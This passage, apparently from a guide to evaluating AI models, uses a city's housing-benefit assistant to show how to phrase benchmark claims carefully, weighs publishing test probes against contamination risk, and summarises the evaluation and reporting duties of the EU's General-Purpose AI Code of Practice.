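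"The updated assistant is 83 percent accurate on housing benefit and more reliable than the current one."

A qualified version could read:

"In one run of suite 3.0 in September, the updated assistant gave the current rule on 73 of the 80 questions that the published rules answer (95 percent interval 85 to 97 percent). It correctly declined and referred the resident on 29 of the 40 questions that the rules do not answer (59 to 86 percent), fewer than the required 36. We found no clear difference from the current model. We did not test longer conversations or languages other than English."

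The new version replaces "accurate" and "reliable" with two behaviours a reader can picture. It drops the combined 83 percent figure, which predates the correction. It also drops the comparison, because a lead of one covered question and two uncovered ones could easily be due to chance.

Benchmark developers and their readers are both tempted to broaden claims about what a score shows. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people treat the score as evidence of logical reasoning.

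A busy councillor may not read four sentences of numbers, so the front page could say, "The update usually gets the published rules right, but it too often guesses when the rules don't cover a question." The evidence supports this claim, though it is less precise than the numbers. If the councillor asks how often residents will get a proper answer, the city should give the estimate weighted by the mix of questions residents ask. Correcting the answer key raises that estimate from about 88 to about 90 percent.

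### Publishing probes or keeping them private

The city also has to decide whether to publish its probes with the report. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Researchers found flaws in half of τ-bench's airline tasks because they could read the tasks and answer keys. A tenants' adviser who read the city's probes might notice that none covers people who have just left prison. Residents also have a fair claim to know how a public service is tested, and if the probes are secret, they have to trust the people who chose them.

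Publishing the probes, however, raises the risk of contamination, because a vendor could train on them. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models did markedly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, probably because of contamination. They recommend holding out some items and suggest adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove the test from their training data, though this works only if developers look for it.

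The city seems to have a stronger case for publishing its test questions than a famous benchmark would. A vendor has little reason to train on one council's 120 questions, and the correct answers are already in public rules. Keeping the suite secret would guard against a fairly small risk while making errors in the suite harder to find. But the city still needs some unseen questions to check its own repairs.

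It could publish the definition, the rubric, the coverage grid and the 90 tuning probes, and keep the 30 held-out probes private until it retires them. The tenants' adviser could inspect those 30 under a confidentiality agreement. Probes based on residents' conversations need separate permission or changed details, however old they are.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Disclosure to a regulator also allows scrutiny without making a test public. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, takes this approach for the most capable models. Providers can sign the voluntary Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

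The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models. Its evaluation requirements are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Before releasing such a model in the EU, a signatory must assess its systemic risks, partly through state-of-the-art evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The signatory must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when it can't find qualified ones. It sends the EU's AI Office a report that includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the regulator can see some of the raw evidence even if the public can't.

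Under the Code, signatories also run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, such as dates, stages of development or amounts of computing. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, perhaps because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. If they plan a change that would have this effect, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. Each update needs a changelog with a version number and date.

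None of this would apply to the city, even if it were in the EU, because it uses another organisation's model, though other parts of the AI Act do cover organisations that use AI systems. The vendor's evaluations under the Code would also help little with housing benefit, since they concern dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the city could ask for similar terms in its contract. Advance notice of each model change and a dated changelog would give it time to run its suite before residents get the new version.
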